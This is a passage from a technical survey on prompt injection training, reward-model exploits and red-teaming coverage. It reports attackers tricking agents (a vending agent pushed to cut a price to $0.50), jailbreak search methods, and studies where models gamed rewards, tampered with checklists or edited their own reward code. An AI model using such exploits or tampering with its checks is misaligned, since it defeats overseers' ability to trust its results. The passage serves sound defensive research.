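OpenAI has applied joint training on a much larger scale to prompt injection, in which text in a model's input is meant to override instructions from its user or developer. The text may come directly through chat, or indirectly through an email, web page or file that the model reads during a task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

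Each round starts with a task for the defender, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining private data. The attacker tests drafts of its attack on the defender, revises them and submits one. If the attack breaks the rules, the attacker earns nothing. Otherwise, the defender continues its task with the inserted text in place. The attacker earns reward for achieving its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

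Both models then update, so the attacker has to find new methods as the old ones stop working. In smaller experiments, defenders trained this way improved faster and became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks developed against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each. Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw their attacker's strategies narrow during training, and two techniques meant to preserve variety did not solve the problem. They suggest that training against several defenders might help.

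The attacks worked outside training. OpenAI's project announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human participants. GPT-Red also developed an attack in simulation that made a live agent running a vending machine cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The trained model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In a separate exercise with indirect injections, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. The hardest tests used GPT-Red's strongest attacks, or datasets and a whole type of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case.

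GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. We cannot credit all of the improvement between releases to GPT-Red, because the models differ in other ways. The smaller experiments with fixed and trained attackers provide cleaner evidence that joint training helps. OpenAI reports that it tested for needless refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures.

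### Prompt injection is not reward hacking

In a prompt injection, someone outside the system writes text to make the model misbehave, but reward hacking doesn't require an attacker. A model can ignore every malicious instruction in its input and still pad its answers because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise lists prompt injection and jailbreaks under robustness, in a separate chapter from its alignment tests.

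The two problems also differ in how easily developers can recognise a failure. A program can often check whether an agent sent data to the wrong address or revealed a secret number, but no comparable check can establish whether a persuasive answer deserves its score. GPT-Red's training improves the defender's behaviour under checks that developers supply, but it does not repair a learned reward model.

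Attackers can exploit those checks. In one exercise, the defender's instructions prohibited pictographic symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker was rewarded for exploiting an ambiguity in the rule. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly used such ambiguities. The researchers also had to reject attacks that already contained the prohibited content and only asked the defender to translate it.

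Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same problem with a language model judge. Their attacker sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing a prompt to elicit the answer, so they gave it no reward when the formatting showed this. They also gave the defender no reward for answering an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which might have hidden harmful content from the judge.

GPT-Red's use of several defenders may be its most relevant feature for repairing reward models. An attack policy trained against several reward models with different flaws might find more varied exploits than Adv-RM did, but GPT-Red's experiments do not test this.

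## Does training against one kind of exploit protect against another?

Training against one exploit can change the scores of others that never appeared in the data, because all scores depend on the same parameters. Suppose a small training step lowers the score of one exploit, y₁, by moving the parameters against the gradient of that score. The score of a second exploit, y₂, then changes by approximately

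change in r(x, y₂) = −η ∇r(x, y₁) · ∇r(x, y₂)

where η is the size of the step. The second score falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, stays the same if they are at right angles, and rises if they point in opposing directions.

In the final linear layer of a reward model, the gradient of a response's score with respect to the weights is the vector that represents the response. Training this layer against one exploit therefore also lowers the scores of responses with similar vectors. If the vectors had one entry for broken language and one for irrelevant content, a misspelled answer might be (1, 0), an answer with random words swapped in (0.8, 0.6), and a fluent answer containing an advertisement (0, 1). A training step that lowers the misspelled answer's score by one point would lower the word-swapped answer's score by 0.8 points and leave the score of the answer with the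 advertisement unchanged. Real reward models represent responses in thousands of dimensions, so developers have to test whether training against one exploit protects against another.

### Training and attacking with edited text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran such tests on reward models and on two kinds of search model. They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters in five ways:

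- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided token swaps use the reward model's own gradients to find replacement tokens that should raise the score.
- Embedding perturbation leaves the text alone but slightly shifts the vectors that represent its tokens, in a direction that increases the loss.
- Sentence insertion adds an unrelated sentence to the response.
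- Paraphrasing trains the reward model to score a response and its paraphrase alike, as Wu and colleagues' penalty did.

For simple edits, token swaps and inserted sentences, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = w · max( 0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y) )²

Here ỹ is the edited version of response y, and w sets the strength of the training. An edit that raises the score by two points adds 4w to the loss, while one that lowers the score adds nothing. The penalty applies to both chosen and rejected responses. A sixth reward model combined all the methods except paraphrasing.

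Tamber and colleagues attacked the reward models with simple edits, token swaps, inserted sentences and natural word swaps. The natural word swaps, in which a language model proposes replacements that fit the context, were absent from training. The team took 100 prompts, each with three rejected responses that every reward model initially ranked below the chosen one. For all attacks except sentence insertion, they edited each rejected response for up to 512 steps, testing 256 candidates at each step and keeping the 16 best. These attacks succeeded if the edited response outscored the chosen one. For sentence insertion, they added sentences to the chosen response without a search and counted any rise in its score as a success.

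The table gives success rates for medium-strength training, with the average number of edits in brackets.

| Training | Simple edits | Token swaps | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
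| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrasing | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on token swaps protected against simple edits almost as well as training on simple edits did. At the highest strength, simple edits succeeded 30.3% of the time after training on token swaps and 29.7% of the time after training on simple edits. Training on simple edits gave weaker protection against token swaps.

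Training on inserted sentences gave some protection against simple edits, but only training that included inserted sentences nearly eliminated the inserted-sentence attack. Training with embedding perturbation raised that attack's success rate to about 4% at the lowest and highest strengths. Training on paraphrases did little against any attack.

These patterns also depended on the type of model. In a model that reorders search results, training on inserted sentences raised the success rate of simple edits from 94.2% to 96.2%.

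The combined reward model did best or tied for best against three of the four attacks. Its average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

### Reading success rates with edit counts

After combined training, attacks using natural word swaps needed 83 edits on average instead of 49, though their success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. When an attack nearly always succeeds within the budget, the number of edits can still reveal a difference.

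An attack's success rate also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Tamber and colleagues showed this by attacking a search model with simple edits. Attacks of up to 128 steps, with 64 candidates per step, succeeded 72.2% of the time before training and 9.3% afterwards. With 512 steps and 256 candidates per step, the rates were 99.7% and 78.0%. A developer who tested only the smaller budget would have thought the training stopped most attacks.

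The average edit counts can also mislead, because a failed attack counts as 512 edits. For simple edits, combined training raised the average from 98 to 276. Among successful attacks alone, it rose from about 68 to 135, so much of the overall increase comes from attacks that ran out of steps.

Some successful word swaps may not be reward model errors. In one published example, the rejected response explains how to build a racial slur generator. After 195 natural word swaps, it ends with a warning that sharing such content is dangerous and generating it is illegal. The response is still worse than a refusal, but the edits made part of it less harmful. Tamber and colleagues likewise note that small score increases after a single natural swap may be reasonable.

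Even so, weak protection against fluent edits matters for RLHF, because a policy is much more likely to exploit the reward model with natural-sounding wording than with broken text.

A larger and more accurate reward model is not necessarily harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues also tested Skywork reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, with no known adversarial training. Simple edits succeeded 57.3% of the time against the version with 3 billion parameters and 84.0% against the one with 8 billion. The smaller version also resisted natural word swaps better than the combined model. Those attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time, with an average of 180 edits. A large, varied set of ordinary pairs may therefore protect against some edits as effectively as targeted training does.

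### Effect on the policy

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and combined reward models of the same size. The policies trained with the combined models drifted less from their starting point, and a language model judge slightly preferred their answers. With high-strength combined training and a KL coefficient β of 0.01, the policy won 46.5% of comparisons with the ordinary run, lost 42.5%, and tied the rest. With β = 0.02, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%.

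Better general accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The high-strength reward model was only 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one on the benchmarks, yet its policies did about as well as those from a medium-strength model that was 0.9 points more accurate.

It is less clear that the gain came from preventing reward hacking. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model beat the untrained model more often with the weaker KL penalty (55.5% of comparisons) than with the stronger one (52.5%). If the policy had been hacking the reward severely, the weaker penalty should have made it worse. The smaller drift with the repaired reward model is consistent with that model having fewer exploits, but the experiment did not track a gold reward during training.

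### When another exploit takes over

Protection against one exploit has little value if the policy can quickly switch to another. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with language model judges that rewarded answers to mathematics problems. They planted 14 known exploits in the fine-tuning data of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, including a lone bracket and "Thought process:". They then predicted which exploit would take hold first from its exposure:

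exposure = how often the policy produces it × how often the judge accepts it

In all 12 main runs where the policy learned an exploit, the first exploit it learned was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one exploit. In two of them, the rule blocked the exploit that had originally taken hold first. Another exploit took its place after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. This is close to a worst case, because blocking one string doesn't train the judge to recognise other exploits. The planted examples also made the alternatives easier to find than usual.

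A correction can also make a different fault worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested a penalty on answer length during RLHF. At the strongest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models already favour confident answers.

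*One Bias After Another* found similar problems in reward models whose developers chose the training data to remove a preference for length. Several of these models now preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. All five reward models in the study, old and new, also favoured a confident wrong answer over the same answer expressed with doubt, so correcting the preference for length had not removed the preference for confidence.

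### Sycophancy and other misleading cues

Protection has spread further in some experiments that train the policy directly. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often changed its answer when a user suggested one. They collected its responses to questions without a suggestion, then added a suggestion to each question and fine-tuned the model to give the original response. The suggested answer was random and sometimes correct, so the model could not learn simply to contradict the user.

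The table shows how much a misleading cue increased the rate of a particular wrong answer. The measures for "Are you sure?" and answer order are slightly different. The control model was trained on its own responses to ordinary questions.

| Cue | Before | Control | Trained on suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
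| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes a wrong argument | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Answers appear in a different order | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The average effect of cues the model had not been trained against dropped by 37%, compared with 12% for the control. Training protected strongly against some of these cues and hardly at all against others, with no obvious pattern. Chua and colleagues suggest that answer order was difficult to protect against because the prompt contained no misleading text for the model to ignore.

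Varied examples helped considerably. Training on 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, placed at different points in the prompt, reduced the effect of the untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% when training used only one wording. Adv-RM had a similar problem when its exploits were too alike.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer models and to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of jailbreaks on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, although the model also refused more harmless requests. The tests mixed jailbreaks seen in training with unseen ones, so it is unclear how much of the protection extended to the unseen ones. The researchers trained against sycophancy and jailbreaks separately and did not test whether training against one reduced the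 other.

They also tried DPO, with the response to the plain prompt as the chosen example and the response to the misleading prompt as the rejected one. DPO often stopped at least as many jailbreaks as consistency training, but it caused more needless refusals. Against sycophancy, it worked very well on the smallest model but was the worst of all the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a negative example therefore did not reliably improve on training with the good response alone.

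### From flattery to reward tampering

A harder test is whether training against mild misbehaviour prevents more serious misbehaviour. Denison and colleagues studied this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) with five tasks that a model could exploit. The first two involved political sycophancy and flattery, and the next two tampering with a checklist. In the last, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward. The researchers trained on the first four tasks in order and used the last only as a test.

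Some models edited their reward without being trained to, in fewer than 1% of trials. The researchers also trained models not to engage in the milder gaming, then tested them again. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that neither this retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated reward tampering. The review describes the finding as striking but cautions that ordinary training may never produce the sequence of tasks used in the experiment.

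McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) later ran a different model, GPT-4o mini, through nearly the same tasks in *Honesty to Subterfuge* and got a weaker result. The original training method produced no reward tampering, and two of the three runs stopped early because the gaming did not spread far enough. When the model could see its reward and try again while generating training data, tampering appeared in two of three runs, though very rarely. They did not try to train the model to stop gaming, so their results do not show how much such retraining protects.

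Their other experiment also shows that, as with the search for text edits, testing on a small budget can make a model look much safer than it is. The model could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, which would normally suggest a true rate below about 0.03%. When it could see its reward and reflect between attempts, it edited the checklist in 2% of trials, and other models did so in up to 97%.

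*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes experiments in which models trained on low-stakes examples of reward hacking went on to find new hacks in other settings. Removing the original hack may not remove the others, because a model may learn a general habit of pursuing the reward, then learn from retraining only to avoid the habit in a few familiar tasks.

### When protection spreads

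Training against one exploit seems most likely to protect against another when the model treats the two as similar and the training examples vary enough that it cannot memorise one form. Simple edits and token swaps both damage the text, which may explain why training on either helps against the other. Human categories of exploits are a less certain guide to whether protection will spread. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, detectors transferred well between sycophancy and excess length but poorly between either of these and code gaming.

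Training against one exploit is less likely to protect against another when the second depends on a different feature, as with inserted sentences, or when the correction makes that feature more rewarding, as when a length penalty increases the reward for confidence. Combining several kinds of negative example is therefore safer than adding more of one kind, but even a varied mixture can leave a large gap in protection, as it did for natural word swaps.

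## How is coverage judged?

Nobody has a complete list of possible exploits, so developers have to judge indirectly how well their training examples and tests cover them. They can score the reward model on known categories of exploit, check how varied their attacks are, attack again after a repair, or estimate from a sample how much they have missed. Preference-learning theory offers a precise measure of coverage, but it is very hard to calculate for a language model.

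### Scores by category

Eight of the 13 categories in RewardHackBench, the test set in *HARVE*, concern law, policy and compliance. In these, the worse response might cite invented cases, leave out part of a legal test, or drop caveats such as "likely" and "in most cases". Two attorneys prepared the questions and sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one fault, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The rewritten answers were only about 1% longer on average, so length is little help in identifying the worse one. The other five categories come from an existing benchmark, and their worse responses include good answers to a slightly different question and fluent answers with factual errors.

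The researchers kept 967 of the 1,203 pairs for testing and measured how often eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher.

| Reward model | Average | Weakest category | Score in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5% | Invented sources | 33.9% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0% | Answer to an altered instruction | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 74.2% | Removed caveats | 21.4% |
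| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 82.8% | Unhelpful extra citations | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0% | Hand-written distractors | 43.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 71.8% | Removed caveats | 40.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.1% | Padding with legal jargon | 60.9% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9% | Missing part of a legal test | 61.4% |

An average can hide a severe failure in one category because each category is a small part of the test. Removed caveats account for 70 of the 967 pairs, so a reward model that got all of them wrong would lose only 7.2 percentage points. GRM-Llama-3.2 ranked 15 of the 70 correctly, but it made no mistakes on answers that reversed the burden of proof. The average of 74.2% does not show that a policy trained against this model could learn to sound certain about everything.

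Category scores are less precise than the average. With 70 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about 10 points in either direction, which matters when comparing two reward models but doesn't explain a score as low as 21.4%.

The more serious limitation is that RewardHackBench tests only the exploits it has categories for. Its responses are all readable, so it would not reveal that a reward model gives high scores to TOMPA's gibberish. The worse responses are also fixed, while a policy in training can keep trying other wordings, so a perfect score in a category shows only that the reward model resists the examples tested.

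### Repairing the weakest categories

*HARVE* also used the categories to compare two ways to repair reward models. For each model, the researchers targeted the three or four legal categories with the lowest scores on the training pairs. The first method fine-tunes the model on RewardHackBench's 157 training pairs, mixed with three or five times as many ordinary pairs. The second, which gives the paper its name, edits the model's final layer without training.

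Let w be the final layer's weights, which turn a response's vector into its score. For each targeted category, the researchers took the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly, about nine per category, and averaged the difference between the worse response's vector and the better one's. This gives a direction that the reward model rewards by mistake. They then changed the weights to

w_new = w − α P w

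where P w is the part of w that lies along the targeted directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose that removing caveats moves a response exactly along one of these directions and earns it two extra points. With α = 1 it would earn nothing, and with α = 1.25 it would lose half a point. The chosen values of α ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited reward model penalised the targeted directions, which risks overcorrection.

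The table averages the published scores of the eight reward models. The fine-tuning row uses the mixture with five ordinary pairs for every added pair, which did better than the other mixture.

| Repair | Targeted categories | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuning on added negatives | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| Edited final layer | 86.2% | 80.9% |

The edit raised the targeted score by 24.0 points (21.1 according to the paper's text). It slightly lowered the score on the other categories for three of the eight reward models, although according to the text it improved for all eight.

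Fine-tuning might have done better with more data, since it used at most 942 pairs and a low learning rate. Its lead on the other categories doesn't show that its protection spread further, because its training data covered all eight legal categories, including some of those counted as "other".

The five general categories are a fairer test of whether protection spreads, because neither repair used them. After the edit, the average score on off-topic answers rose from 66.8% to 72.5%, while the score on polished answers with hidden faults fell from 79.8% to 78.7%. The researchers did not train policies against the edited reward models, so it is unknown whether the edit delays reward hacking.

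### How varied the attacks are

Developers can also check the variety of the exploits they find. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) sorts adversarial prompts into a grid of ten harm categories by ten attack styles. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another. The new prompt replaces the one already there if a judge finds that it draws a more harmful response. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded.

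Near-copies of one prompt can fill many cells of the grid, so a full grid doesn't guarantee broad coverage. The method assigns each prompt to the cell its rewrite was meant for, without a classifier to check that it belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discarded rewrites that were too similar to the original. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the overlap in wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

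Later work has changed both the search and the measure. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also trains the model that generates the attacks, which the earlier grid methods did not do. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) has no preset grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text. *ASPIRE* (2026), which studies prompt injection, measures how evenly the confirmed failures are spread across categories. One of its measures is the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories:

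D = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of failures in category k. Suppose a search finds 100 failures in four categories. If 97 are in one category and the other three have one each, every category is represented but D is only 0.06. With 25 in each, D is 0.75.

Coverage can be measured without categories by calculating distances between texts. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) follows up Bullwinkel and colleagues' observation that a trained attacker's strategies narrow. Tava trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters against a smaller defender in three runs, used an embedding model to turn each attack into a vector, and averaged the distances between attacks that pursued the same harmful request. By the end of training, this average had fallen to 61% to 63% of its starting value, while the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded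 had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

Part of the drop is due to the attacks growing longer during training, since longer texts tended to be closer together on this measure even before training. When Tava compared only texts of similar length, 68% to 72% of the original distance remained.

Distance can also stay high when attacks narrow to fewer strategies. After the last update, the first and third runs had kept almost the same share of their original distance, 64% and 62%. But 79% of successful attacks in the first run presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, compared with 32% in the third, where three other strategies accounted for most of the rest. The Gini-Simpson index would be about 0.37 for the first run and 0.74 for the third. The strategy figures rely on automatic labels, which give each attack only one strategy even if it combines several.

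Varied attacks are not necessarily effective. *OpenRT* (2026) reports that the Mousetrap method succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 97.5% of attempts with a diversity score of only 0.17, while the more varied TreeAttack succeeded in 11.0%. It also gives Rainbow Teaming a diversity score below 0.001 because that method's prompts were virtually identical across requests. This is hard to reconcile with the moderate overlap that Samvelyan and colleagues measured, so a diversity score is of little use without details of how diversity was measured and how the method was run.

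All these counts also depend on the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) picked out 274 attacks on a financial-services system that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted as successes, seemingly for the wrong reason. One of the researchers reviewed them and found that none had achieved its intended goal. Because the team selected suspicious cases, the result doesn't show how common such mistakes are. But each one could make a category look tested when no attack in it had worked.

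### Attacking again after a repair

Repeating the search after a repair tests whether the attacker can still find failures. In *ARES*, 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure in the original system, but only 4.3% did after the policy and reward model were repaired. The researchers take this as evidence that the repair was comprehensive. They describe the remaining failures as more complex or ambiguous, and expect that removing them all would cause many needless refusals.

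The second search apparently used the same attacking model and the same lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics, so the low rate is little evidence about other kinds of attack. Even at a rate of 4.3%, the longest search the method allows, 15,000 attempts, would find about 645 failures.

Running a new search for attacks is much more informative than testing on held-out attacks from earlier searches. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, fine-tuned the model on safe responses to the prompts from 12 runs, and tested it on the prompts from the other three. The success rate of these held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the fine-tuned model achieved a success rate of 39%. The held-out prompts were not in the fine-tuning data, but the search had developed them against the original model, so they were not tailored to weaknesses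 that remained after fine-tuning or that fine-tuning had introduced.

Changing the attack makes the test more demanding. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried an existing attack, PAIR, and its success rate fell from 14% to 0%. This is evidence that the protection spread, but PAIR was a weak attack on this model from the start. The tests with edited text showed that a reward model can resist one attack much better and another hardly at all.

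### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A model that fails in 0.3% of cases, or 3,000 times in a million uses, still has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. In general, if a model passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

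The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same distribution as later use, and that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If the 1,000 prompts come from only 50 templates, and prompts from the same template always pass or fail together, the developer effectively has 50 tests and the bound is 5.8%. Some crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study reused templates.

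When a search does find failures, a developer may want to know how many kinds it has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

probability that the next failure is a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / failures found

If 12 of 200 successful attacks are each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. The estimate treats an attack picked at random from the 200 as the next to arrive. That attack would be of a new kind only if none of the other 199 were like it, which is true of 12 attacks.

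The estimate gives the probability of finding a new kind of attack, not the number of kinds left to find. The 6% could represent one fairly common exploit or hundreds of rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the attacks. If the categories are very broad, every kind found may appear more than once, and the estimate then drops to zero even though coverage hasn't improved.

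Good-Turing also assumes that each attack is an independent draw from the same distribution. An attacker that learns from its successes violates this assumption by repeating whatever works. As its attacks become less varied, fewer kinds of attack appear only once, so the estimate falls even if many exploits remain undiscovered.

Reward hacking undermines both calculations because training changes the policy after the test. Suppose an exploit appears once in 100,000 responses from the starting policy, and the reward model scores it five points above everything else. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it. With β = 0.5, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the other responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The exploit then makes up about 18% of the policy's responses, 60 times the upper bound from the earlier test. Developers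 can sample again at later checkpoints, but each result applies only to the checkpoint sampled.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt produces a specified bad behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts increases. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values, after taking logarithms, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

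For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 6.91 and 4.61, so the tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the value by two thirds. If the pattern continues, the value falls to 3.07 for 10,000 prompts and 2.05 for 100,000. The developer would then expect the worst prompt to have a 4.6% chance of producing the behaviour at 10,000 prompts and a 13% chance at 100,000, though these scales are too large to test directly.

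Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using 900 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among 90,000 prompts to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for these requests, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

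Most of these tests tracked the probability of a single harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. A smaller test sampled full responses and checked them for a keyword. Predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct in three quarters of cases.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. The developer also has to name the behaviour in advance. A forecast could therefore estimate how often a fixed policy will flatter its users across millions of prompts, but wouldn't reveal an exploit that nobody had thought to measure. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts during deployment, which would help if conditions change gradually.

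### The coverage coefficient

Preference-learning theory compares how often the policy gives each response with how often that response appears in the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio:

C = max over x and y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and μ(y|x) is the probability of that response in the process that generated the preference data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case in which the data come from the starting policy, so μ equals π₀.

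In the example of the rare exploit, training raised its probability from one in 100,000 to about 18%. Suppose the exploit is no better than the other responses, but the reward model overrates it by five points and scores everything else correctly. The average squared error is 25/100,000, or 0.00025, on the original data and about 0.18 × 25, or 4.5, on the trained policy's responses, which is about 18,000 times as large. A reward model can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on its own data and badly wrong on the responses of a policy trained against it.

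Negative examples reduce the ratio directly. If the developer finds the exploit and adds enough pairs that the exploit makes up 1% of the responses in the data, the ratio falls from 18,000 to 18.

Song and colleagues prove that the reward lost to the reward model's errors is at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error on the original data. For DPO, C must limit the ratio for every possible policy, because DPO's loss controls the policy only on responses in the data. In their counterexample, the starting policy gives only two of three possible responses. A small error on those two can leave some probability for the third, which never appears in the data. For RLHF, C must limit the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. This is because RLHF's KL penalty applies to the responses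 the policy generates.

An experiment supports this explanation. Song and colleagues modified DPO by adding a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses, and tested it on summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0, and the win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

The coefficient is almost impossible to measure for a language model because it is a maximum over every possible response, and a sample can easily miss the response with the highest ratio. The upper limit across all policies is also extremely large. If the starting policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, so a policy that always gave that response would have a ratio of about 10³⁰.

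Limiting the KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios. At a divergence of 2 nats, a response that the policy gives 10% of the time can have a ratio of up to about e²⁰, or 485 million. When collecting the data, the developer also doesn't know which policy training will produce, so they don't know the relevant ratio.

A large coefficient doesn't always mean that the reward model will fail. The ratio treats two wordings of the same exploit as unrelated responses, but a reward model may learn about one from the other. In another example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the difference between the first two rewards determines the third relative to them, so the third response can get the right score even if it is absent from the data.

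### Does benchmark accuracy predict resistance to hacking?

Developers most often compare reward models by their accuracy on a general benchmark. In RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the reward model must pick the best of several responses instead of choosing between two. A high score does not rule out severe exploits. The Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 almost always scored TOMPA's gibberish higher than GPT-5's answers.

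Important repairs to a reward model can also leave its benchmark scores almost unchanged, as Adv-RM's did. The repaired reward model in *ARES* improved greatly on complex adversarial instructions, but its overall score on the original RewardBench rose only from 94.8% to 95.5%.

Benchmarks do not agree closely on which reward models are best. *HARVE* tested its eight unedited reward models on the hard section of RM-Bench, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Skywork-Llama-3.1 came first on RewardHackBench but fifth on RM-Bench. The correlation between the two rankings of all eight models is only 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer could choose a different model depending on the benchmark.

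A benchmark can also miss a rare exploit. A set of 3,000 responses from the starting policy has only a 3% chance of containing an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses. Benchmark accuracy can help developers reject a poor reward model, but to learn when a policy will start to exploit a good one, they have to train a policy against it and track the gold reward.

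## Does a repaired reward model hold up under long training?

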